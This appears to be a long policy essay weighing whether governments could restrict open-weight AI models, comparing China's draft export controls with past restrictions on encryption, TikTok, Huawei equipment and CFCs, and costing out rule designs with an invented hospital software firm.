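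When a developer stops releasing weights, a few users try to build replacements. After OpenAI withheld GPT-3's weights, volunteers founded EleutherAI and trained smaller open alternatives. Replacing today's leading models would be much harder because they cost far more to train.

### Why dependence did not prevent these moves

Most people outside China who depend on Chinese open-weight models have no vote there and little access to its ministries. Chinese officials face no consequences at home for the draft's effect on an American start-up or another country's health ministry. The US government treated foreign users similarly in June, when it ordered Anthropic to cut off their access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

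Chinese AI companies had much more influence. Officials began work on the draft in the first half of 2026, according to Yuyuan Tantian, and the commerce ministry said it had consulted the main companies before publishing it. Lawyers who took part in the discussions said the published version reflected many of the companies' concerns. The draft's generous treatment of open source is consistent with the weaker version of the dependence argument, in which organised interests narrow a restriction without stopping it. But the companies known to have taken part produced AI models, and they may have cared more about foreign sales than about anyone's reliance on open weights.

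Chinese businesses that use these models would lose less than foreign ones because an export rule does not stop a developer from supplying customers at home. But a public download is available in every country, so if the government refused permission for one, Chinese users would have to obtain the weights privately or use a hosted service. Officials who refused releases might therefore hear objections from domestic users.

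Foreign reliance can even be a reason to impose controls. ChinaTalk observes that in recent years the export catalogue has mainly listed technologies in which China's dominance gives it leverage over other countries. Its second article, *MOFCOM's New Rules* (2026), describes officials searching for new sources of leverage as other countries reduce their dependence on Chinese rare earths. If the same reasoning applies to AI models, the supplying country has more reason to restrict them as foreign reliance grows, which is the opposite of what the dependence argument predicts.

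Open weights give China little leverage, though. It can threaten to withhold future models, but users can keep running the ones already released, and a serious threat would encourage them to find another supplier. Rare earths give it more leverage because factories that use them need a continuing supply.

Meta and Alibaba did not need anyone's consent to keep weights private. Users who dislike the decision can complain or leave, but the developer loses no direct revenue when someone who paid nothing for the model leaves. The learning-based lock-in that Xu and colleagues describe suggests a further motive, since a developer can build reliance through open releases and later make money from it by no longer releasing weights.

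Users still have some influence through competition. A developer that closes its models may lose attention, outside improvements and customers for its other products to a rival that stays open. This may be partly why OpenAI published gpt-oss and Meta announced Glimmer. Competition gives developers a reason to keep some models open, but not necessarily their most capable ones.

### The case that Beijing is not closing anything

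The Chinese government presents the draft as a limited measure. A researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences argued in Global Times' *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China* (2026) that foreign commentators had exaggerated the controls and ignored how much would remain free to export. The ministry also promised to remove technologies from the catalogue as they became outdated.

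China has good reasons to keep its models open. According to ChinaTalk, openness has earned Chinese developers trust, global users and brand recognition, though it has cost them revenue. RedMonk points out that the state supports companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot through an $8 billion investment fund, partly because it sees open weights as a way to lead in AI by 2030. Blocking their releases would give part of that advantage to American competitors such as Reflection.

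Thorbecke's *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* falls between these reassurances and the alarm abroad. She argues that Beijing is showing that it can shut off the flow of models but isn't doing so. This seems the most reasonable reading so far. On this reading, the draft is weak evidence that a government will cut off a widely used supply, but better evidence that it can give itself the power to do so while many people depend on that supply.

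This power could matter later even if officials approve every early application. They would already have defined which models they control, and they could intervene before publication. If a new model proved dangerous, they could withdraw automatic approval for models like it and examine each one. The United States has no such approval step for open-weight models.

### Why a ban by a user country is different

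When Meta stops publishing weights, its users may still download a rival's model, but a government that bans businesses from using open-weight models removes that option for every business in its jurisdiction. The government also has to find violators among thousands of firms, whereas a developer can withhold weights by keeping the files on its own servers. The table compares who makes each decision and what people who lose access can do.

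| Decision | Who decides | Who loses access | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta keeps Muse Spark's weights private | Meta | Users everywhere | Switch supplier, keep Llama or pay for a closed model |
| China refuses an export licence for new weights | Chinese officials | Mostly foreign users | The same, with little chance of changing the decision |
| The United States bans business use of Chinese models | Congress or the administration | American businesses | Lobby, sue and vote, or switch to American models |
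| The United States bans publication of dangerous models | Congress or the administration | Users everywhere, along with American developers | Americans can lobby, sue and vote |

The first two cases therefore provide little evidence about whether Congress could pass the third or fourth measure, because American users of Qwen are constituents of their own government and not of China's. If American policy moves them to American open-weight models, a growing share of the people who depend on the next release will be voters in the country that decides whether to allow it.

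Relying on individual developers to stop releasing weights is also an unreliable way to keep a dangerous model out of circulation. Suppose six companies could each publish such a model, and each independently had an 80 per cent chance of keeping its model private. The chance that all six would do so is 0.8^6, or about 26 per cent. The last company still releasing weights might also gain the users the others gave up, which would make it less willing to stop.

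A national rule can apply to all of a country's developers. Since most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, a strict Chinese licensing system could reduce the supply of dangerous models more than an American ban on using them would. American developers could still publish theirs unless the US government stopped them, and their users can vote that government out.

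## What happened when other widely used technologies were restricted

Governments have often restricted products that their own voters and businesses already used. In the 1990s the United States gave up most of its controls on exporting encryption. It put off a ban on TikTok for a year, until the app's Chinese owner sold most of the American business. It is still paying small telecoms companies to remove Huawei equipment. It also joined other countries in phasing out CFCs, chemicals that damage the ozone layer. These four cases show which conditions helped or hindered restrictions, but not how often restrictions succeed, because the cases were chosen for their different outcomes.

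### Encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. For decades the US government classed almost all encryption products as munitions, and a company needed a licence naming the customer to sell one abroad. Diffie and Landau (2005), in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, judged that this policy worked for forty years and then collapsed within ten. Both worked for Sun Microsystems, a computer company that stood to gain from looser rules.

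Few civilians wanted encryption until the internet spread, when shops, banks and their customers needed it to protect payments and private messages. By then a typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad. Making one product with strong encryption for Americans and a weaker version for foreigners was expensive, so US restrictions on exporting strong encryption also limited its supply at home.

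The US government relaxed its encryption export rules in steps. In 1992 it agreed to approve products quickly if their keys were no longer than 40 bits, which a personal computer could crack in about a month. In 1998 it relaxed the rules for keys of up to 56 bits. Each extra bit doubles the work of cracking a key, so a 56-bit key takes about 65,000 (2^16) times as much work to crack as a 40-bit key. By then, however, customers had come to expect 128 bits. New rules in January 2000 largely dropped key length as a test and let companies export most mass-market products after a single review. These rules appeared to satisfy industry, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology* (2001).

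Commercial users and vendors played a large part in loosening American controls on encryption exports. In a November 1996 memorandum, reprinted in *Law of E-SIGN* (Reams 2002), President Clinton cited encryption's widespread civilian use and the value of the market to the American economy. In 1999 a bill to loosen the controls passed five House committees, and the administration gave way before the full House voted. Diffie and Landau add that Vice President Al Gore, who was running for president, needed Silicon Valley's support. But foreign companies were also ready to sell encryption that American companies could not export, and programmers were posting free encryption software online, where the government had little hope of controlling it.

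Of the four cases, this one supports the dependence argument most, since the controls held while few people needed encryption and failed once many did. But the government had restricted encryption before civilians depended on it, and the restriction still did not last. Restricting open-weight models early might likewise only delay the conflict until more people wanted them. The case also counts against Howard's fear that an early restriction could never be undone. However, the encryption controls mainly benefited intelligence agencies, and companies that sell closed models might defend a profitable ban more stubbornly than those agencies did.

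A few weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, Senator Judd Gregg called for new controls on encryption. No other member of Congress joined him, and he soon dropped the idea. Diffie and Landau say there was no evidence that encryption had contributed to the intelligence failures. This case raises doubts about Alexander's expectation that a harmful incident will produce a ban. Even a very large disaster may not bring back a restriction on a popular technology if investigators can't connect the technology to the disaster.

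Like encryption software, open-weight models cost almost nothing to copy, businesses build them into other products, and foreign suppliers can replace American ones. But a leading AI model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, whereas a handful of programmers could write strong encryption, so a government that wants to stop new AI releases has far fewer developers to watch.

The law may also treat model weights differently from encryption code. American courts disagreed about whether the constitutional right to free speech protects encryption source code. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*, the result generally depended on whether judges considered the code expressive or functional. Weights may look more functional, because nobody can read billions of numbers the way programmers read source code.

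### TikTok

Congress passed the TikTok law in April 2024 because officials feared that China could collect Americans' data through the app or influence what they saw. The law barred app stores and hosting companies from distributing, maintaining or updating TikTok unless its Chinese parent, ByteDance, gave up control of the American business. The deadline was 19 January 2025, and the president could extend it once, by up to 90 days, if a sale was making progress. Two days before the deadline, the Supreme Court upheld the law in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), though it accepted that the law burdened the expression of 170 million American users.

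TikTok went offline for several hours (Fortune, 2026). On his first day in office, Trump ordered the Justice Department not to enforce the law for 75 days. He then delayed enforcement four more times, by 75, 90, 90 and 120 days (Fox Business, *Trump, Bondi sued over TikTok deal that allegedly 'subverted' congressional authority*, 2026). ByteDance completed the sale on 22 January 2026, a day before the last delay ran out (Axios, *TikTok divestiture deal closes*, 2026) and 368 days after the original deadline.

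The sale may not have achieved what Congress wanted. Two investors in rival companies sued in March 2026, arguing that the sale broke the law. They said ByteDance still owned the algorithm that recommends videos and would license it to the new company, according to CBS News' *Tech investors sue Trump administration, accusing it of violating TikTok ban* (2026). ByteDance also kept 19.9 per cent of the business, just under the legal limit. By July, government lawyers had concluded that officials could use the app again, according to Techdirt's *Government Lawyers Say Trump Admin Can Use TikTok Again* (2026).

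Trump gave users' reliance on TikTok as a reason for saving it. His order of September 2025, the White House's *Saving TikTok While Protecting National Security*, cited the app's 170 million users, the creators who made a living on it and the businesses that advertised there. CNA's *Trump, Bondi face lawsuit over approval of ByteDance TikTok US asset sale* reported that even the investors who sued over the sale wanted a new deal rather than a ban. It put the number of American users at 200 million by then.

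However, TikTok was already about this popular when large majorities in both parties voted for the law. Reliance did not stop Congress, but it may have made the president less willing to enforce the law against an app that people used every day. Trump may also have had other motives. The lawsuit alleges that the deal rewarded his political allies, which he would have had reason to do even if fewer people had used TikTok.

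A law against open-weight models could end the same way as the TikTok law, but the political pressure would probably be weaker, because most people who use a product built on Qwen or Kimi don't know it and wouldn't miss the model itself. TikTok is also easier to shut off. It needs servers, app stores and regular updates, so a few companies could disable it within hours. A government could have hosted copies of Kimi K3 shut off in much the same way, but not copies on users' own machines.

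### Huawei

American officials feared that China could spy through telecoms equipment made by Huawei and ZTE, or disrupt it. A law that took effect in 2020 required the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the telecoms regulator, to reimburse smaller carriers for removing, replacing and disposing of it. The main group of applications contains 126 from carriers with no more than two million customers each.

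Ending the carriers' reliance was expensive. Their approved costs came to $4.98 billion, but Congress first provided only enough money for the FCC to promise about 39.5 per cent of that, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Returns $3.08 Billion to Treasury after Spectrum Auction*. Congress let the agency borrow the rest in December 2024, and the FCC later repaid the loan by auctioning radio frequencies.

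Once full funding was available, most carriers had until 8 May 2026 to finish their replacement projects. In June the FCC's *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Eighth Report* (2026) listed 53 of 126 projects as complete. Only 13 were complete in December, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Nearly Half of Rip and Replace Projects Done, FCC Tells Congress* (2026). Most of the other carriers received extensions. In their latest updates, 35 per cent of carriers reported trouble obtaining new equipment, 15 per cent worker shortages, 15 per cent bad weather and 11 per cent delays over permits or site access.

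More than six years after the law, fewer than half the projects were complete. Shortages of money and equipment explain the delay better than resistance does. The carriers were small and had little reason to fight the rule, since other manufacturers sold replacements and the government eventually promised to cover the full cost.

A company that has built its product on a Chinese model is in a similar position to these carriers, though switching would usually cost it much less. $4.98 billion would cover 83,000 firms if switching cost each one $60,000, the invented figure used earlier for a heavy user. It would not cover the higher ongoing cost of using a closed model.

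The removal of Huawei equipment is a better guide to banning Chinese models than to banning dangerous ones. Officials objected to the supplier, not to what the equipment could do, so carriers could buy equivalent equipment from other companies.

Checking compliance would also be harder for AI models. The FCC can send inspectors to see whether a company has removed an antenna, and in May 2026 it proposed a $14,000 penalty for a company that had refused inspectors access to two sites. An inspector could find out which AI model a company's product uses, but could not prove that nobody had kept a copy of the restricted model.

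### CFCs

Refrigerators, air conditioners, spray cans, foams and electronics factories used chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs. In 1974 two scientists proposed that the chemicals were destroying the ozone layer, and the industry disputed this for the next decade. British researchers reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. Two years later, governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve CFC production over about ten years. In 1990 they agreed to end production by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the deadline for developed countries up to 1996. By 2010, ozone-depleting chemicals as a group were 98 per cent phased out, according to the Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol*.

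DuPont, the largest CFC producer with about a quarter of the world market, made restriction easier by twice dropping its opposition. In 1986 it accepted international limits. In March 1988 it announced that it would stop making the most damaging CFCs, three weeks after its chairman had refused to do so (Los Angeles Times, *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*). New scientific findings had appeared in between. CFCs also mattered little to DuPont's business, since they made up only 2 per cent of its sales and earned low margins (Smith 1998). *There's money in the air* argues that regulation offered DuPont a more profitable market in replacements.

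Smith's account of DuPont suggests that substitutes for CFCs appeared partly because governments acted. The company spent nothing on developing them in the early 1980s, when the danger seemed to have been exaggerated. It raised this spending to its normal level for research only after governments had signed the Montreal Protocol, and eventually invested more than $500 million. Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, puts more weight on companies' own decisions, which showed governments how strict the rules could be. Both accounts are plausible, because stricter rules made substitutes more valuable, and new substitutes made it easier to tighten the rules further.

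Some industries depended less on restricted technologies than they claimed. Electronics companies had called CFCs essential for cleaning circuit boards, and the US military, their largest customer, required their use. Then AT&T and others found different cleaning methods or ways to avoid cleaning. World consumption of CFC-113, the main cleaning chemical, fell from 276,700 tonnes in 1988 to 126,500 in 1992. Godfrey's warning that a ban on open models would threaten hundreds of companies may be similarly exaggerated, though nobody can be sure until the companies have to look for alternatives.

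Other users were slow to change. Refrigeration and air conditioning used more ozone-depleting chemicals in 1990 than in 1985. As the deadline approached, American car makers pointed out that 140 million cars needed CFCs to keep their air conditioning working. The government feared angry drivers and asked DuPont to continue production for another year. DuPont was still producing CFCs in 1995. The users who depended on CFCs won a short delay, but by then they could no longer stop the phase-out.

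An earlier, narrower rule seems to have made it easier to restrict CFCs later. In 1978 the United States banned them in most spray cans, which halved American consumption and cut DuPont's CFC business by a third, according to Smith. The ban showed that spray cans worked without CFCs, and it left DuPont with less CFC business to defend ten years later. Limits on government purchases of Chinese AI models might have a similar effect if they lead suppliers to stop using those models entirely.

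Meta and Alibaba are the open-weight developers most like DuPont. They have other large businesses, already sell closed models, and might gain from a rule that pushed users towards paid services. Moonshot and Reflection have less other revenue to rely on if open-weight models were restricted.

### The cases side by side

The table compares the four cases and adds open-weight models for reference.

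| Case | Substitutes available | Number of suppliers | Visible harm | Political weight of users | Treatment of existing stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption exports | Weaker products, or strong ones from foreign companies | Many, including volunteers | Little that the public could see | High, through the computer industry | Software already abroad stayed in use |
| TikTok | Rival apps, but users would lose their audience | One | Feared more than seen | Very high, with 170 million users | The app continued under new owners |
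| Huawei equipment | Equipment from other manufacturers | Two main Chinese companies | Feared more than seen | Low, since the carriers were small | Carriers remove and dispose of it at public expense |
| CFCs | Few at first, many within about five years | Fewer than 20 large producers | Measured damage to the ozone layer | Low in most industries, high among car owners | Old machines kept running on shrinking supplies |
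| Open-weight models | Closed models for most uses, none for some | A few leading developers and many hosts | Some attacks, with the role of open weights unclear | Growing, with suppliers in the lead | Copies last indefinitely |

The availability of substitutes explains the outcomes better than the amount of visible harm. Carriers and most CFC users could carry on with their business after changing products, but a bank with weak encryption or a TikTok creator without followers could not. Visible harm is a weaker explanation because the government is removing Huawei's equipment without having shown the public a disaster, while the attacks of September 2001 did not bring back controls on encryption.

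It also mattered who would profit from the change. DuPont could sell replacements for CFCs, and other manufacturers could sell equipment to Huawei's former customers, but encryption controls could only cause American software companies to lose sales to foreign rivals. A restriction on open-weight models would benefit some American companies if it moved customers to closed models. Meta and Google also stood to gain from a TikTok ban, but the app survived, so having rivals who would profit is evidently not enough to make a restriction succeed.

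Reliance delayed or weakened the restriction to some degree in all four cases. It probably helped defeat only the encryption controls, where foreign competition and free software also played a part. The four cases fit the weaker version of the dependence argument better than the strong one.

### Copies that nobody can collect

The main difference between weights and most of the other products is that weights are almost free to copy and the copies never wear out. Carriers can dismantle Huawei's equipment, and TikTok's new owners can move its data to American servers. CFCs leak out of old machines, so supplies run down after production ends. Of the other products, only encryption software is as easy to copy and as lasting as weights, which was one reason the controls on it failed. The government investigated Philip Zimmermann, who had written a strong email-encryption program called PGP, for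 over a year but never charged him. By the time the investigation ended, MIT Press had published the program's source code as a book.

When CFCs were phased out, car owners still needed them to recharge the air conditioners they already had. A restriction on new open-weight releases would be less disruptive for users who don't need upgrades, because a hospital, for example, could keep running its old model.

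Delaying restrictions on open-weight models would do more harm, however, than the delays with TikTok or CFCs did. When the United States put off enforcing the TikTok law, it accepted about a year of additional risk, which an effective sale could have ended. An extra year of CFC production added a limited amount of gas to the atmosphere. If, for example, developers were publishing a new open-weight model with dangerous capabilities every three months, a year's delay would add four more models that no later compensation, sale or inspection could remove from circulation.

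## Rules that existing users would have less reason to oppose

The encryption controls and the TikTok law met resistance partly because they threatened things people already used and could not easily replace. A government could avoid this when restricting open-weight models by setting a capability threshold above all current models, exempting weights that are already public, passing a law that takes effect only if a test shows danger, giving trusted users a new model first, or helping pay for substitutes. Each design would give users less reason to object, but some would also leave more dangerous models in circulation. None would satisfy opponents who don't depend on open models, such as chipmakers.

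### An invented hospital software firm

Suppose a firm sells 40 hospitals software that drafts discharge summaries. The hospitals run it on their own machines because they don't let patient records leave the building. The firm built it by fine-tuning version 3 of an open-weight model. The model's developer has now finished version 4, and tests show that it can guide someone with little training through making a dangerous virus. That puts it above a biological-risk threshold. The firm has no use for this ability and wants version 4 only because the summaries would contain fewer mistakes.

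The product earns $1 million a year with version 3 and would earn $1.2 million with version 4. An equally good closed model would cost $300,000 to adopt and $250,000 a year more to run, which comes to $310,000 a year if the firm spreads the adoption cost over five years. A ban on all commercial use of open-weight models would leave the firm $310,000 a year worse off than it would be with version 4. If the hospitals refused to use a closed service, the firm would lose all $1.2 million a year.

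### A capability threshold that exempts current models

Under this design, developers must test new models and may not publish any that exceed the threshold. The developer bears most of the burden because it pays for the tests and may lose a release. The firm keeps version 3 and forgoes $200,000 a year, or $50,000 a year if the developer later publishes a safer version with three-quarters of the improvement.

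A rule that applies only to new models removes the objection that it would break products that already work. *Beyond the Binary* argues that governments need not withdraw existing models, many of which would probably count as low-risk, and that open access may remain appropriate for most later ones.

In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) warn that a computing threshold becomes a less reliable guide as developers learn to train equally capable models with less computing power. If efficiency doubled every year, matching a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take about 1.25 × 10^25 in three years. Toh and Jain would let heavy use of computing power move a model into a stricter category, but would rely mainly on tests of dangerous abilities to decide which models are too risky to publish.

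Those tests have to cover what the model can do after users modify it. Toh and Jain cite an experiment that removed the safety training from a version of Llama 2 for less than $200. Version 4 should therefore fail if refusing dangerous requests is all that makes it safe. According to Transformer, OpenAI tested for this before releasing gpt-oss by fine-tuning the model to perform malicious tasks. It then published the weights because it judged gpt-oss no more dangerous than existing models.

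That standard can drift if developers apply it loosely. If each new model is allowed to be 10 per cent more dangerous than the last, the eighth could be more than twice as dangerous as the model they started from (1.1^8 ≈ 2.1). The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, included a moving threshold. It controlled exports of advanced chips and of the weights of the most advanced closed models. According to the National Law Review, it exempted any model trained with less computing than the most advanced open model. This made sense for closed models, because there is little point in guarding a model that is weaker than one anyone can download. If the same threshold were applied to open models, each release could raise the limit for the next.

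### Grandfathering released weights

If the government grandfathered version 3, the firm could keep it even if a better test later put it above the threshold. Many businesses would value this assurance. According to the Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea*, nearly half of the founders who answered a Y Combinator survey used open-weight models in their products.

The exemption's value to the firm depends on what it covers. If it covers only existing installations, the firm can't sell to a 41st hospital and needs permission to fine-tune version 3 again when medical guidelines change. Under the Diffusion Rule, by contrast, a model derived from open weights stayed exempt unless the extra training exceeded 2.5 × 10^25 operations, or 25 per cent of what the most advanced open model had needed, whichever was higher. If version 3 has 70 billion parameters and the firm trains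 it on 100 million tokens, it uses about 4 × 10^19 operations, roughly 600,000 times less than the first of these limits. But criminals who remove a model's safeguards also use very little computing, so regulators can't use a limit of this kind to distinguish them from the firm.

Grandfathering leaves the public to bear the harm if an exempt model proves dangerous. An announced cut-off date also encourages developers to publish early, an incentive ChinaTalk noticed in China's draft controls. If a firm published a model a week before the deadline, it would lose nothing, and everyone would have permanent access to the model even if it helped people make viruses. A legislature could reduce this risk by backdating the cut-off to the day it announced the rule, or by denying the exemption to any model above the threshold.

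### A rule that takes effect on a test result

A legislature could also pass a law now that restricts publication only once an independent evaluator reports a specified result, such as novices using a model to complete most of the steps needed to make a pathogen. Version 4's result would trigger the restriction for that model and similar ones. Until then the firm would lose nothing, and it could avoid promising its customers an upgrade that might never come. Afterwards it would lose $200,000 a year, as under an ordinary threshold.

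This design addresses the objection that a restriction is premature. Legislators who disagree about when models will become dangerous could still vote for the same law. The law would still place some burden on developers now. They would have to submit models for testing before publication, as Amodei proposes, because a later result would come too late to stop version 4.

The two-period example gives a rough idea of how accurate the test has to be. The expected loss from dangerous models with no restriction is 50 units, so raising the chance of a successful later restriction by 0.1 is worth 5. False alarms also have a cost. If *f* is the chance that the test wrongly blocks safe models for the whole second period, the expected cost is

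(1 − p) × B2 × f = 0.9 × 20 × f = 18f

The law is worth having if *f* is below 5/18, or about 28 per cent. So a fairly inaccurate test would be good enough, provided that passing the law early did make restriction that much more likely.

The law could also fail because of a dispute over the result. Suppose the trigger is a success rate of 50 per cent among novices, and the evaluator finds 46 per cent with a margin of error of six percentage points. The developer would have a reasonable case that the law does not apply yet. Legislators could decide in advance whether the law applies when the margin of error includes the threshold.

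### Vetted users before everyone else

A developer could first give a risky model to approved organisations and publish it only if further tests and better defences made that safe. *Beyond the Binary* suggests limiting downloads to credentialed researchers, much as the medical database UK Biobank limits access to its data. Other researchers could experiment in a "sandbox", a controlled environment where they could use a model without obtaining its weights. Giving researchers these kinds of access would answer the objection that a restriction stops safety research. Developers would have to pay for vetting and monitoring, and applicants would have to wait.

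Toh and Jain would sort users as well as models. Students and the public would have free access to models of limited ability. Businesses and researchers would have more capable models, some as open weights and others only after registration and identity checks. Frontier models would not be publicly downloadable. Vetted organisations would use them through hosted services or access agreements that record use and allow access to be withdrawn. A model would go into the strictest category required by any one of its abilities, autonomy, field of use, intended purpose or safety record. Version 4 would therefore go into the top category even though the firm wants it only for discharge summaries.

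The firm is not a research institute, so it may not qualify for access under either proposal, and a hosted service would not suit its hospitals. If it did receive the weights, it would have to install them at 40 sites. If each site had a 1 per cent chance of leaking them in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year would be 1 − 0.99^40, or about 33 per cent. With 200 sites, it would be 87 per cent. A vetted release can remain secure if few organisations hold the weights, but then it satisfies few of the users who might oppose the rule.

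The June 2026 order against Anthropic shows that vetting can limit access to a select group. Two weeks later, the Commerce Department made an exception for "certain trusted partners", according to the National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. Fable returned on 1 July with more safeguards, but Mythos remained limited to approved American institutions. Just Security published a more basic objection, that requiring developers of open models to check their customers' identities would destroy the core of open access.

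### Help with substitutes

Governments could subsidise closed models or provide public computing so that others can train safer open ones. This would shift the cost of a restriction from users to taxpayers, as the US government did when it paid carriers to replace Huawei equipment. Small firms could then no longer object that they can't afford to switch.

In the example, subsidising a closed model would be poor value. The firm can keep using version 3, so blocking version 4 costs it only $200,000 a year, but the government would have to pay $310,000 a year to provide a closed model of the same quality. The subsidy would also achieve nothing if the hospitals refused to use the closed model. Its biological safeguards might also block some legitimate work, such as summarising the case of a patient with an unusual infection, just as cyber safeguards blocked Hugging Face's investigators.

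Public computing may be better value because many firms can share the result. If 300 similar firms each lose $200,000 a year, their combined loss is $60 million, which might justify paying someone to train a medical model without the dangerous ability. The Centre for Future Generations recommends that public bodies buy from European open-weight developers so that Europe gradually relies less on foreign ones. But such support could also create developers who would later oppose limits on publishing their own models.

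The table measures each loss against free use of version 4.

| Design | What happens to version 4 | What the firm loses |
|---|---|---|
| Capability threshold | The developer may not publish it | $200,000 a year, or $50,000 if a safer version follows |
| Grandfathering | It is exempt if it came out before the cut-off | Nothing if exempt, otherwise $200,000 a year |
| Dormant rule | Its test result brings the restriction into force | Nothing before the result, then $200,000 a year |
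| Vetted release | Only approved organisations receive it | $100,000 if approval takes six months, plus security costs, or $200,000 a year if refused |
| Help with substitutes | It stays private and the government subsidises an alternative | From nothing to $200,000 a year, depending on the help |

Under every design, the firm loses less than it would under a ban on commercial use. It still has some reason to object, especially if competitors abroad can use version 4.

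### What the law could reach

Whether foreign competitors could use version 4 would depend on where its developer was based and where the weights were stored. In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) argues that an American ban could reach platforms such as Hugging Face and cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which would make a banned model about as unattractive to ordinary businesses as other goods on the dark web. He concedes that the law could not easily reach foreign hosts and customers.

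The hospital firm would obey such a ban because it has auditors and customers to worry about. The ban might also stop some would-be bioterrorists, if Alexander is right that most of them are inept.

Export controls would have to apply before a model's weights became public, because American export law does not cover published technology. Khawam's point about chokepoints matters here for that reason. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* notes that open-weight models have so far not required licenses because nobody can contain their distribution after publication. The order against Anthropic shows how quickly officials can act before publication. Mayer Brown (2026) warns that if Commerce now treats AI models as controlled technology, the precedent could extend well beyond one or two developers.

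The Diffusion Rule also formally applied to closed weights that a foreign company had trained in facilities built around American AI chips. A similar rule for unpublished open models might cover some Chinese ones, though the US government would struggle to enforce it against a company in Beijing. MacCarthy would instead require any model sold in the United States to comply with American safety rules. That would give Alibaba, which sells hosted access, more reason to comply than a developer that earns nothing from American downloads.

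Derivatives raise even harder questions. The Atlantic Council asks how a ban on Chinese models would apply to an American company that runs one on local servers, to a start-up that has improved one, or to a derivative that someone later hosts in Europe. The hospital firm could be in all three situations if version 3 were Chinese and the firm had a European customer. *Where the Weight Lies* (Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers, 2026) raises the broader question of whether a government could implement a ban on open-weight models at all.

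A licensing law would probably also be challenged in court. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, but recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system. Adding those protections could delay a restriction, but a law that courts uphold would be more useful than an order they suspend.

### Whether pre-set triggers hold

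There is little evidence from AI. The Diffusion Rule did set a date in advance, though it was not a danger trigger. According to Faegre Drinker (2025), companies had to comply from 15 May 2025. Kharon reported that just before then, the Commerce Department told officials not to enforce the rule, repeating the industry's complaint that it "would have stifled American innovation". The text is still in the regulations, and the department could start enforcing it again without notice. In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, concluded that officials should have submitted to Congress the decision not to enforce the rule.

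Users of open-weight models had little reason to oppose this rule, since it exempted published weights. It still failed, because a new president agreed with critics outside that group.

In 2025, Anthropic acted on a trigger in its own voluntary policy and added safeguards to its closed model Claude Opus 4 because of possible chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. That policy did not bind other companies. *Beyond the Binary* points out that DeepSeek's updated R1, whose weights anyone could download, scored higher than Claude Opus 4 on general tests of ability. Those tests did not measure the same dangers, so R1 may have been less risky.

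In other fields, laws that set cuts or bans in advance have a mixed record. A 1997 American law required automatic cuts to doctors' Medicare fees when spending exceeded a target. Congress allowed a cut in 2002, then passed 17 laws to prevent later ones and repealed the requirement in 2015. Automatic federal spending cuts that Congress agreed to in 2011 did begin in March 2013, two months late, though Congress soon eased them. Thirteen states had passed laws to ban most abortions if the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*. When it did so in June 2022, most of these bans took effect within about two months, though courts blocked some.

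Doctors, an organised group, would have borne the cost of the Medicare cuts, and few people campaigned for the cuts. The abortion laws, by contrast, had a committed movement behind them. A handful of cases can't establish a general rule, but on this evidence a trigger is more likely to hold if somebody powerful still wants it when it is due to take effect.

### Finding defenders for a dormant rule

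A law that imposes no burden today attracts little opposition, but it may also attract little support. In August, Astral Codex Ten asked who was leading the campaign against open weights and answered, "Nobody's admitted to it." Companies that sell closed models might defend a restriction, but their support would make it seem to serve their own interests.

Opponents can also organise before a rule takes effect. MacCarthy thinks the July campaign by Nvidia and the Little Tech Association partly explains why the White House exempted open models from its voluntary review. If he is right, the campaign weakened a testing scheme that would have placed almost no burden on users. Legislators could similarly weaken a dormant rule by raising its threshold a little after each popular release.

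The government could promise users compensation that begins only when the restriction does. If the hospital firm would lose $200,000 a year without version 4 but receive $250,000, it would have a reason to defend the trigger. However, the government would have to set the money aside in advance. If it paid only 39.5 per cent at first, as with the Huawei carriers, the firm would receive about $99,000 and would be better off fighting the restriction.
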